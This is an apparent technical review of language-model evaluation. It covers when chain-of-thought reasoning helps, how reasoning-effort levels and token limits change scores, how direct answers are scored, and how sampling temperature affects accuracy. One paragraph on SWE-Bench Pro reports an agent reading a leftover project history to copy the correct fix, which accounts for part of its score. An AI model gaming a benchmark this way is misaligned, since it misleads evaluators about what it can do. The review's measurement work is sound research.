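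In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) used no demonstrations. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed its text back with a short prompt for the answer. An OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier arithmetic test.

In the same year, Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater and named the set BIG-Bench Hard. With worked solutions as demonstrations, PaLM beat the human average on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. They concluded that direct answering had seriously understated what the models could do.

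BIG-Bench Hard is less varied than its 23 tasks suggest, so these results are limited evidence that chain of thought helps with hard questions in general. Most of the benchmark requires arithmetic, logic or following an algorithm (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024, *To CoT or not to CoT?*). One task that looks like a test of spatial reasoning mainly requires counting steps.

### Which tasks gain

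Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences to find out how widely chain of thought helps. They found 110 papers that compared it with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

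Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave the same picture. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but there was little or no difference on questions about common sense, language or reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. This may be why Gemini Ultra's unrouted vote over 32 chains of thought beat its direct answers on MMLU by only one point. (The equals sign is less useful for deciding in advance which questions need reasoning, because it may appear only after the model has started to reason.)

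Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Most of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from carrying out the plan, and models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and a conventional solver carried it out. In the pencil question, a model hardly needs written steps to set up 17 × 24, but it may well need them to get 408.

Most of this evidence comes from models that reasoned only when prompted to. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of newer models on seven benchmarks. They divided the gain in points by the factor increase in generated tokens, so a five-point gain with five times the tokens scores 1. The AIME 2025 mathematics problems had the highest average. LiveCodeBench also averaged above 1, as did a test of following detailed instructions, which is neither mathematics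 nor formal logic. Returns were low on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, although both are difficult. Wani and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when each step constrains the next, and that it cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

A version sold as non-reasoning may still write out its steps, so comparing it with the reasoning version can understate the gain from reasoning over direct answering. On the instruction test, the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 tokens and the reasoning version generated 48,000. Wani and colleagues attributed the higher count to a fault, such as endless repetition, and left the pair out of their averages.

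### When the written steps are less accurate than a direct answer

Reasoning before answering can make models less accurate on questions about images. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested 15 open models on two-option questions, such as which of two shapes is in front. The models either chose an option straight after the question or first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of the eight models tested on the main set of 2,850 questions, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. One part of this set exaggerates the losses, because the front shape was always drawn larger and a model could answer from size alone. Without that part, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

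When Zhang replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length in a separate turn, accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of direct answering, so the length of the text did not cause the drop. Showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, so the drop was not simply due to lost information from the image.

After writing out their reasoning, the models answered mostly from that text rather than from the image. Zhang mirrored photographs left to right, which reversed the correct answer. When seven models answered directly, mirroring had an average effect of 69.6 points, on a scale where 100 means that the answer always followed the image. The effect was only 3.4 points when the prompt kept the reasoning written about the original photograph, with its conclusion removed.

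Whether reasoning helps on these questions therefore depends on whether the relation a model writes down is more accurate than its direct answer, and on whether it then draws the right conclusion:

| Model and test | Direct answer | Written relation | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, drawn shapes (front one larger) | 82.1% | 61.5% | 61.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision, depth in photographs | 76.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% |
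| InternVL3-8B, drawn shapes (size and height uninformative) | 63.7% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D, drawn shapes (size and height uninformative) | 88.2% | 93.0% | 75.1% |

The middle column covers only replies that stated a relation. The first two models stated relations that were less accurate than those implied by their direct answers, and then answered accordingly. InternVL3-8B stated more accurate relations, and part of that gain carried over to its final answers. Molmo-7B-D also stated more accurate relations, but its final accuracy fell by 13 points, mostly because it mishandled questions that worded the relation the other way round. When Zhang inserted a correct statement that F was in front of K, Molmo-7B-D was right 99.0% of the time on questions that repeated those words and 17.1% of the time on "Is K behind F?"

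An average score can hide gains and losses on particular kinds of question. On a mixed set of 767 questions about natural images, reasoning did not significantly change any model's overall score, but it lowered accuracy by about 7 points on judging relative depth and raised it by almost 9 points on judging height. Two open models trained to reason, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points on the drawn shapes whose size and height gave no clue to the answer, so the losses are not inevitable.

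### Asking for reasoning from models that already reason

Many models now write out their steps without being told to, so the instruction "think step by step" may add nothing. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested the instruction on GPQA-Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. Among five models without built-in reasoning, it raised average accuracy compared with a prompt that required an immediate answer. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, most models also wrote some reasoning when given no instruction, so part of the apparent gain came from using a comparison prompt that prevented them from responding as they normally would.

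The instruction also made some models less consistent. The number of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2%. This standard is very strict, because a model that gets a question right 98% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right in all 25 trials. A few errors on easy questions can lower this score even while better answers to hard questions raise the average.

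For models with built-in reasoning, the instruction changed average accuracy by +2.9% for o3-mini, +3.1% for o4-mini and −3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and responses took 20 to 80% longer. Zhang's test of six newer commercial models on deliberately difficult drawings gave similar results. Asking for written steps changed accuracy by −1.6 to +1.9 points, and GPT-6-Astra gained the most, from 91.3% to 93.2%.

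The prompt that asks for a direct answer does not measure direct answering for these models in either test. The commercial models in Zhang's study produced hidden reasoning tokens on 51.7% to 100% of the queries that asked for a direct answer, depending on the model and the test. The comparison is therefore between hidden reasoning alone and hidden reasoning with additional text. Adding a phrase to the prompt no longer controls whether these models reason, and for many of them the setting that matters is the amount of reasoning.

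### From a switch to a dial

Developers usually offer this setting as an effort level, such as low, medium, high or extra-high. Some let the user set a maximum number of reasoning tokens, called a token budget. The same name can refer to different mechanisms, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to an effort keyword in the prompt. Qwen3 enforces its budget by interrupting the reasoning. During training, Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget set for each problem.

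Models can use very different amounts of reasoning at similarly labeled effort settings. In an experiment on ambiguous references, *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) recorded an average of 7,611 reasoning tokens per trial for GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and 1,076 for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

Several benchmarks give scores for the same model at different reasoning levels. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images, *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the kind of data work large companies need, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. A dash means the model does not have that level or no score is available.

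| Model | Test | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | *CaveBench* | 59.5 | – | 74.0 | – |
| Gemini | *CaveBench* | 15.5 | – | 8.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | *Argo-Bench* | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | *Argo-Bench* | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | *Argo-Bench* | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | *Argo-Bench* | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
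| GPT-5.5 | Word meanings | 95.0 | – | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | Word meanings | 93.1 | – | 92.9 | – |

Accuracy usually rises most with the first increase in reasoning effort and less with later ones. A model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, whereas the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3% on word meanings. Wani and colleagues found that going from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points to GPT-5.5's score on GPQA-Diamond and 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. But on Argo-Bench, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, and the last increase still added between 1.9 and 11.5 points.

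Some of the declines in the table are under a point and may be due to chance. The Gemini model's drop on CaveBench, from 31 correct answers out of 200 to 16, is less likely to be. Results for single topics are much less certain. Sol went from 4 correct answers out of 10 to all 10 on driven pendulums, and from 7 to 5 on stress patterns in transparent materials, a difference of only two questions.

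Comparing different models is a poor way to judge the effect of reasoning effort. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, models that used more reasoning tokens tended to have lower pass rates, apparently because the tasks were harder for weaker models, which therefore used more tokens. When the researchers raised each model's effort separately, five of ten improved significantly, four did not change and one got worse.

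A model that solves more questions overall with more reasoning can also miss some that it solved with less. On GPQA-Diamond, Sun and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was correct. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had missed at low effort, but missed 5 that it had solved, for a net gain of 16. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per level, and in a separate check with four runs, losses were about as common as chance would produce. The losses are therefore not proof that more reasoning made those tasks harder.

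Higher reasoning effort can also make an agent look up the answer more often. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix software, and its original test environment contained a project history that could reveal the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of the apparent improvement in problem-solving had come from finding the existing repair.

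With reasoning turned off, an agent can still write commands, read the results and try again, so it is not answering directly. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. On tasks that a model could solve at any level, the top level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

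Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest reasoning effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds the first answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. The approach is sensible when a reliable check exists, but the 88.6% includes second attempts made after the check rejected the first, so it isn't comparable with a score from one attempt.

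### Reasoning that runs out of room

More reasoning also makes it more likely that the model will reach a limit before it answers. Measured accuracy is then

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where f is the share of outputs that finish, a is the accuracy of those, and b is the accuracy the grader records for the ones cut off. Suppose that at low effort 98% of outputs finish and 80% of these are correct, while at high effort 85% finish and 90% of these are correct. If cut-off outputs count as wrong, the scores are 78.4% and 76.5%. Reasoning longer made the finished answers better and still lowered the score.

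Cut-off outputs are sometimes scored as correct. With Verma's 256-token limit, only 41% of Qwen3-8B's outputs on GSM8K finished, yet accuracy was about 52%, so unfinished outputs must have been scored as correct on at least a tenth of all the questions. Some of these may already have contained the answer, and others may have happened to stop at the right number. Excluding unfinished outputs would also distort measured accuracy, because the outputs that finish early tend to be for easier questions.

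Agents can also run out of steps or context. In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that got worse with more effort, falling from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and used up its 20 allowed steps in 91.9% of its failed rounds. On Argo-Bench, all 65 runs that filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, came from Qwen 3.8 Max. Its window is shorter than the other models', which may explain part of its decline at high effort.

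When a token budget interrupts the reasoning and the model is then asked for an answer, it can still use whatever it has worked out so far. A limit on the whole output may instead cut the model off before it answers, leaving nothing to grade. Points lost this way are weak evidence of how well the model was reasoning.

### Two ways of scoring a direct answer

To measure the benefit of reasoning, evaluators need a reliable score without it. They can read the model's written answer or compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Zhang compared probabilities. The prompt ended with "Answer: (", and the option letter with the higher probability counted as the model's choice, so the model had no room to reason first.

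Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can give a different result from letting the model write freely, because the comparison ignores any other words the model might write. Suppose that after "Answer:" the model gives 70% probability to the word "The", 12% to B and 8% to C. The comparison selects B. If the model wrote freely, it would probably begin with "The answer is", and after those words C might be more likely than B. It might also start explaining its choice, and then the evaluator would no longer be measuring a direct answer.

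A model may also tend to choose certain answer letters regardless of the question, and small changes to the prompt can shift this tendency. When Zhang put neutral text between the question and "Answer: (", accuracy fell by up to 9.3 points. Moving the neutral text to a separate turn of the conversation removed almost all of this loss, which suggests that the length of the text did not cause most of it.

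When the options are words, evaluators also have to decide whether to correct for their length. Suppose the options are "Lima" and "Mexico City", and the model gives 20% to "Lima", 30% to "Mexico" and, after "Mexico", 60% to "City". The probability of "Mexico City" is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%, so "Lima" counts as the model's answer. Some evaluators correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. That gives 42% for "Mexico City" and 20% for "Lima", so "Mexico City" becomes the answer even though the model's probabilities have not changed.

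Reasoning before answering and answering directly can give similar results on ordinary multiple-choice questions with a suitable prompt, as they did in Verma's MMLU test. If the results differ by much, the prompt or the grader needs checking before anyone attributes the difference to reasoning.

### Frontier models made to answer at once

Greenblatt scored written answers but left the models almost no room for reasoning. He first showed each model ten solved problems in the same form and told it to answer immediately with "just the number". For Anthropic's models, he also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model could only continue from there. Other companies' models did not allow this, so he put "Answer:" at the end of the question instead.

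He then tried giving the models more text to process before the answer, though none of it was reasoning. In one version the prompt contained five copies of the problem. In the other, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. These are some of the results on the 907 competition problems:

| Model | Immediate answer | Five copies of the problem | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% and 46.1% (two runs) | 53.7% | 53.3% |
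| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |

The best models of late 2025 could solve almost half of these problems without writing out any reasoning before answering. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor. When the prompt contained five copies of the problem, the model solved about half of those it had estimated would take three to four minutes.

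Counting to 300 surprisingly helps, even though the numbers contain nothing about the problem. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, filler of this kind adds computation inside a single pass. In the pencil question, the extra positions could give the model more room to work on the two multiplications, but it would still have to finish both before the subtraction, within the same number of layers. This fits the size of the gains, since filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6 points and written reasoning raised it by 45.

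Greenblatt tested whether mentioning the filler was enough to raise accuracy. When the prompt mentioned the filler but did not contain it, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, close to its original 45.2%. A reader of the post suggested another reason why repeating the problem may help. A model processes each token using only the text before it, so it processes the opening facts in the first copy before the question has appeared. When it processes the second copy, the whole problem is already in the preceding text.

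Neither method reliably helps every model. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, including ten copies of the problem in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, but counting to 100 lowered it to 31.8%. Two evaluators measuring its accuracy without reasoning could therefore get results more than 36 percentage points apart if one used copies of the problem and the other used counting.

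Greenblatt had first considered older tests, including MATH and past AIME papers. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90% of those problems correctly without reasoning first, and its success did not depend on how hard they were. It had most likely memorised many of the answers in training. Memorised answers raise the score for answering directly and leave little room for reasoning to improve it, so those tests would have made reasoning look far less useful than it was on the less familiar problems.

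## How temperature changes the accuracy of a single answer

Raising the temperature makes a model less likely to answer some questions correctly and more likely to answer others correctly. A benchmark average combines the two effects, and for many models it changes little between T = 0 and T = 1. Accuracy eventually collapses at higher temperatures, but the temperature at which this happens varies widely across models and tasks.

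### One question at different temperatures

At T = 0, an ideal model is either always right or always wrong on a question. (Real systems can vary slightly even then, which is a separate problem.)

The three-letter example from the first section shows how this changes at higher temperatures if we include more of the vocabulary. After "Answer:", C has a score of 2, B has 1 and A has 0. Suppose 1,000 unsuitable tokens, such as fragments of unrelated words, each have a score of −8.

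| T | Chance of an unsuitable token | Success rate if C is correct | Success rate if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 87% | 12% |
| 1 | 3% | 65% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 77% | 11% | 7% |

If C is correct, the success rate starts at 100% and only falls as the temperature rises. If B is correct, it starts at 0%, peaks at about 24% near T = 1.1 and then falls as unsuitable tokens are sampled more often. Each unsuitable token is very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined probability rises from 3% at T = 1 to 42% at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature can therefore have little effect on accuracy at first and then reduce it suddenly.

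The slope of the temperature formula explains why there is only one peak:

dp_i/dT = p_i × (z_avg − z_i) / T²

Here z_avg is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities at temperature T. As T rises, a token becomes more likely while its score is below z_avg and less likely while its score is above it. Near T = 0, z_avg almost equals the top score, and it falls as T rises. The top token's score is always above z_avg, so its probability only falls. B's probability rises until z_avg drops to B's score of 1, then falls.

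This rule covers a single draw, but an answer of several hundred tokens takes several hundred draws, and many different texts may be correct. Only measurement can show whether the success rate for such answers also has a single peak as temperature changes.

### Measured profiles of single questions

Orly and colleagues measured the success rate on each question at different temperatures and called the resulting curve the question's temperature profile. They tested four open models on LiveCodeBench, MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, which asks what one character in a story believes about another character's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. With 1,500 answers, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 1.3 percentage points.

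As in the example, nearly all the profiles either started at 100% and fell, or started at 0%, rose to a peak and then fell. The few exceptions were mostly too small to tell apart from chance.

Part of the regularity in these profiles comes from the method. Orly and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each question's results and allowed it only one peak, because they saw no sign of double peaks in the data. They took no samples at T = 0 and instead inferred the values there from the fact that an ideal model is deterministic at that temperature. They also dropped questions whose success rate never reached 0.1%, so the profiles do not describe problems that a model almost never solves.

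A model can often answer some questions correctly at a slightly higher temperature even though it always misses them at T = 0, because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a solution can start in three ways. At T = 1, the first has a probability of 34% and leads to a wrong answer, while the other two have 33% each and lead to the right one. Greedy decoding (T = 0) always takes the first, so it is always wrong. The model is right 60% of the time at T = 0.1 and 66% of the time at T = 1.

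Orly and colleagues counted a temperature as efficient for a question if the model's success rate there was at least half its peak for that question. For every model on every benchmark, the range of efficient temperatures narrowed on average as questions became harder, though hardness explained only about 2% of the variation for Mistral 7B on MATH-500. The best temperature usually rose with hardness, but for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 its average fell from 1.14 to 0.99, excluding questions whose peak success rate was very close to zero.

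### Why the average can stay flat

Suppose a test has 100 questions of the kind in the first table. The most likely letter is correct on 40 of them, and the second most likely is correct on the other 60. The average accuracy is 40% near T = 0, 42% at T = 0.5 and 40% again at T = 1. The model's chance of success on every question has changed by T = 1, but the losses on the first 40 questions cancel the gains on the other 60. At T = 1.5, unsuitable tokens lower accuracy on both kinds of question, and the average drops to 23%.

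Real averages can behave in the same way, but not for every model. These are the average single-answer scores on LiveCodeBench from Orly and colleagues:

| Model | T = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.1% | 58.5% at T = 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 34.4% | 38.9% | 40.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 40.8% at T = 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8% | 18.1% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 18.6% at T = 0.3 |
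| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.1% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 5.1% at T = 0.7 |

(The averages leave out questions that a model never or almost never solved, so scores in different rows are not comparable.)

Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points between T = 0.1 and T = 1, but on many questions its answers became less consistently right or less consistently wrong. The same results imply that if it answered a question twice, exactly one answer would be right 6% of the time at T = 0.1 and 14% at T = 1.

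GPT-OSS 20B gained 6.4 points between T = 0.1 and T = 0.9. An evaluator who chose a very low temperature to be safe would have understated what it can do on this test. The best temperature for a single answer also changed from one benchmark to another:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.125 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.425 |
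| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The high values for Hi-ToM come largely from how Orly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those on which a model's success rate had stayed below 30% at every temperature in a first round. This removed nearly every question the model gets right at T = 0 and left those on which it can only gain from some randomness. The grader also accepted the first valid option anywhere in the reply. With 15 options, even a rambling reply that names one at random is right one time in 15, which is better than giving the same wrong answer every time. These values are not a reason to run Qwen3-8B at T = 2.5 in normal use.

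### Tests that found no effect between 0 and 1

The best-known early test is *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024). Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a 100-question multiple-choice exam drawn from ten existing sets. Each model reasoned step by step and answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Accuracy did not change significantly with temperature for any model. With GPT-3.5 only, they also tried five kinds of prompt and a 1,000-question exam, and again found no significant overall effect.

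Renze and Guven's data show slight signs of the gains and losses on single questions. On two of the ten sets, a law-school logic exam and SAT mathematics, the statistical test detected a difference between temperatures, although the averages stayed similar. They traced the difference to T = 0, where GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none. Its success rates were more mixed at higher temperatures.

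The test found no significant effect, but it could have missed a small one, especially with only 100 questions. Most of the nine models got slightly worse as the temperature rose. The test also treated the scores at each temperature as separate groups instead of comparing each question's results across temperatures, which makes small changes harder to detect. One of the nine, Llama 2 7B, did no better than guessing and put 39% of its answers in the wrong format, so it could hardly have shown an effect on problem-solving.

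In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 on newer models and more questions, holding all other settings fixed. They wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model achieves complete recall if it gives every documented version and nothing false.

| Model | Complete recall at T = 0 | Complete recall at T = 1 |
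|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.93% | 20.66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.81% | 16.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% |

The largest difference is 0.46 points, or about five questions. This time the statistical test compared results on the same question across temperatures, and it found no significant change. This is good evidence that temperature matters little when these models recall facts and answer in at most three sentences. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where the model must produce long, exact output.

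### Greedy decoding compared with sampling

On mathematics and programming, models can lose a lot of accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared one greedy answer per question with the average of many answers sampled at T = 1, without any top-p limit. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, along with GSM8K and the short programming problems of HumanEval. In each cell, the greedy score comes first and the sampled average second:

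| Model | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 83.2 / 82.2 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 64.6 / 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

Sampling changed accuracy on MMLU-Redux by at most about three points, and Llama-3-8B scored higher with it. On HumanEval, however, Llama-3-8B lost almost 27 points with sampling. Losses on GSM8K ranged from 0.7 points for GPT-4-Turbo to 11.5 for Qwen2-7B and 26.6 for the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

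Qwen2-7B's success rate on one GSM8K question falls with temperature. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not sign him up again if the classes he attends cost more than $10 each. How many classes can he miss? The model's greedy answer, 4, was correct, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong.

The greedy reasoning was also wrong, although Song and colleagues present this as a case where greedy decoding solves the problem. The model subtracted the $6 price of a class from 10, when it should have subtracted the minimum number of classes Manny has to attend, which is 60 divided by 10. Its answer was right only because both numbers are 6. A model that is always right at T = 0 may therefore have followed one line of reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, and its lower success rate at T = 1 may be a better measure of how well it understands the problem.

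The same study included tests with no single correct answer, in which a judge compares two responses. Most models did slightly better with sampling on one of these, AlpacaEval, and worse on another, Arena-Hard. About half the requests in AlpacaEval are for information, while more than half of those in Arena-Hard involve programming.

### Where accuracy collapses

In Renze and Guven's test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly above T = 1 and reached zero at about T = 1.6, by which point its text had become incoherent. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) looked for such drops in 12 open models. They tested six abilities at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, asking each question three times.

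Larger models kept following instructions at higher temperatures than smaller ones did. Instruction following dropped sharply between T = 1.0 and 1.3 in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, between 1.3 and 1.6 in those with 6 to 13 billion, and between 1.6 and 1.9 in those with 40 to 80 billion. Model age does not explain this order, because several of the medium and large models are older than the small ones.

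Some abilities were also more sensitive than others. The table gives the variation across temperatures for the most sensitive model in each group (apparently relative to its average score, since several values exceed 100%):

| Ability tested | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 192% | 163% | 77% |
| Creative writing | 187% | 155% | 82% |
| Instruction following | 155% | 117% | 22% |
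| Summarisation | 154% | 89% | 4% |
| Causal reasoning | 146% | 49% | 19% |
| Learning from examples | 122% | 56% | 20% |

Li and colleagues tested causal reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and medium and large models improved slightly at T = 1.3. Translation performance fell the most in small models and the second most, after creative writing, in large ones, probably because a good translation leaves little freedom in the choice of words.

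The temperatures at which accuracy drops depend on the setup. Li and colleagues compressed the models to four bits per parameter to save memory, but three models tested at higher precision gave similar curves. They also set top-p to 0.9, and without this limit the drops would probably have come at lower temperatures. In the example with 1,000 unsuitable tokens, top-p = 0.9 removes all of them at T = 1, because the three letters together have more than 90% of the probability. At T = 1.5 the letters have only 58%, so about 760 of the unsuitable tokens remain.

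Like demonstrations, a better temperature can raise a score merely by making the answers readable. Li and colleagues built a program that picks a temperature for each prompt and tested it on WiC, a task in which the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.6% at T = 1 and 50.0% with the chosen temperatures. But each question has only two possible answers, so guessing would also score about 50%.

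### Low temperatures and long reasoning

A long chain of thought gives a model many chances to get stuck at a low temperature. Suppose a model has tried an approach that doesn't work, and at T = 1 it has a 60% chance of starting the same approach again and a 40% chance of trying something else. With greedy decoding, it starts the same approach again every time. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is 84% at T = 0.1, 29% at T = 0.2, 3% at T = 0.5 and 0.6% at T = 1.

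Real loops are harder to leave than this, because the repeated text becomes part of the model's input. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that each repetition of a phrase made the model more likely to repeat it again. A model caught in a loop usually reaches its output limit before it can answer, though direct answers are too short for loops to develop.

Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0. In its prompting guide, Google says the model's reasoning is optimised for this setting and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. By contrast, Renze and Guven recommended T = 0 for problem-solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. Google's guide contains no measurements of how often Gemini 3 loops at low temperatures or how much accuracy it loses.

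Several developers of open models also recommend temperatures well above zero. Pan and colleagues list these settings as the recommended ones for the models they tested:

| Models | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, with reasoning | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| OLMo | 0.6 | 0.95 | – |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the Qwen and Gemma settings, top-p and top-k then remove unlikely tokens, which keeps some variety in the reasoning while reducing the risk of an absurd token.

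The available measurements do not show widespread looping at T = 0, but they come from a task that is unlikely to cause it. In the factual-recall test, Pan and colleagues left reasoning on by default and counted a run that produced no answer as failed recall. If T = 0 had caused many endless loops, failed recall should have risen. It fell slightly in three of the four models and rose by 0.9 points in Gemma-4-31B. They also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at T = 0 in their main comparison, against the advice for Gemini 3, and it came second of 32 models, with 2.2% failed recall. They did not test it at T = 1, so it might have done better at that setting.

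The experiments by Orly and colleagues do not settle the question for long reasoning either. On MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, they switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and made GPT-OSS go straight to its final reply. Looping could explain GPT-OSS 20B's lower score on LiveCodeBench at T = 0.1, but so could greedy choices that lead to a wrong program. A proper test would run reasoning models on hard problems at several temperatures and separately count the outputs that never finish.

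### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how easily one bad token can spoil an answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fatal mistake, a 20-token answer has a 98% chance of avoiding one, and a 500-token program has a 61% chance. If a higher temperature raises the per-token risk to 0.3%, these chances fall to 94% and 22%. This fits the small differences in factual recall and the large ones in programming.

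Length cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the study by Song and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's greedy responses were twice as long on MMLU-Redux as on GSM8K, yet sampling raised its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and lowered it on GSM8K. A model may still answer a multiple-choice question correctly after a clumsy sentence or even a wrong step, since it only has to pick the right one of four options. An arithmetic slip usually changes the final number, and a misplaced symbol can stop a program from running.

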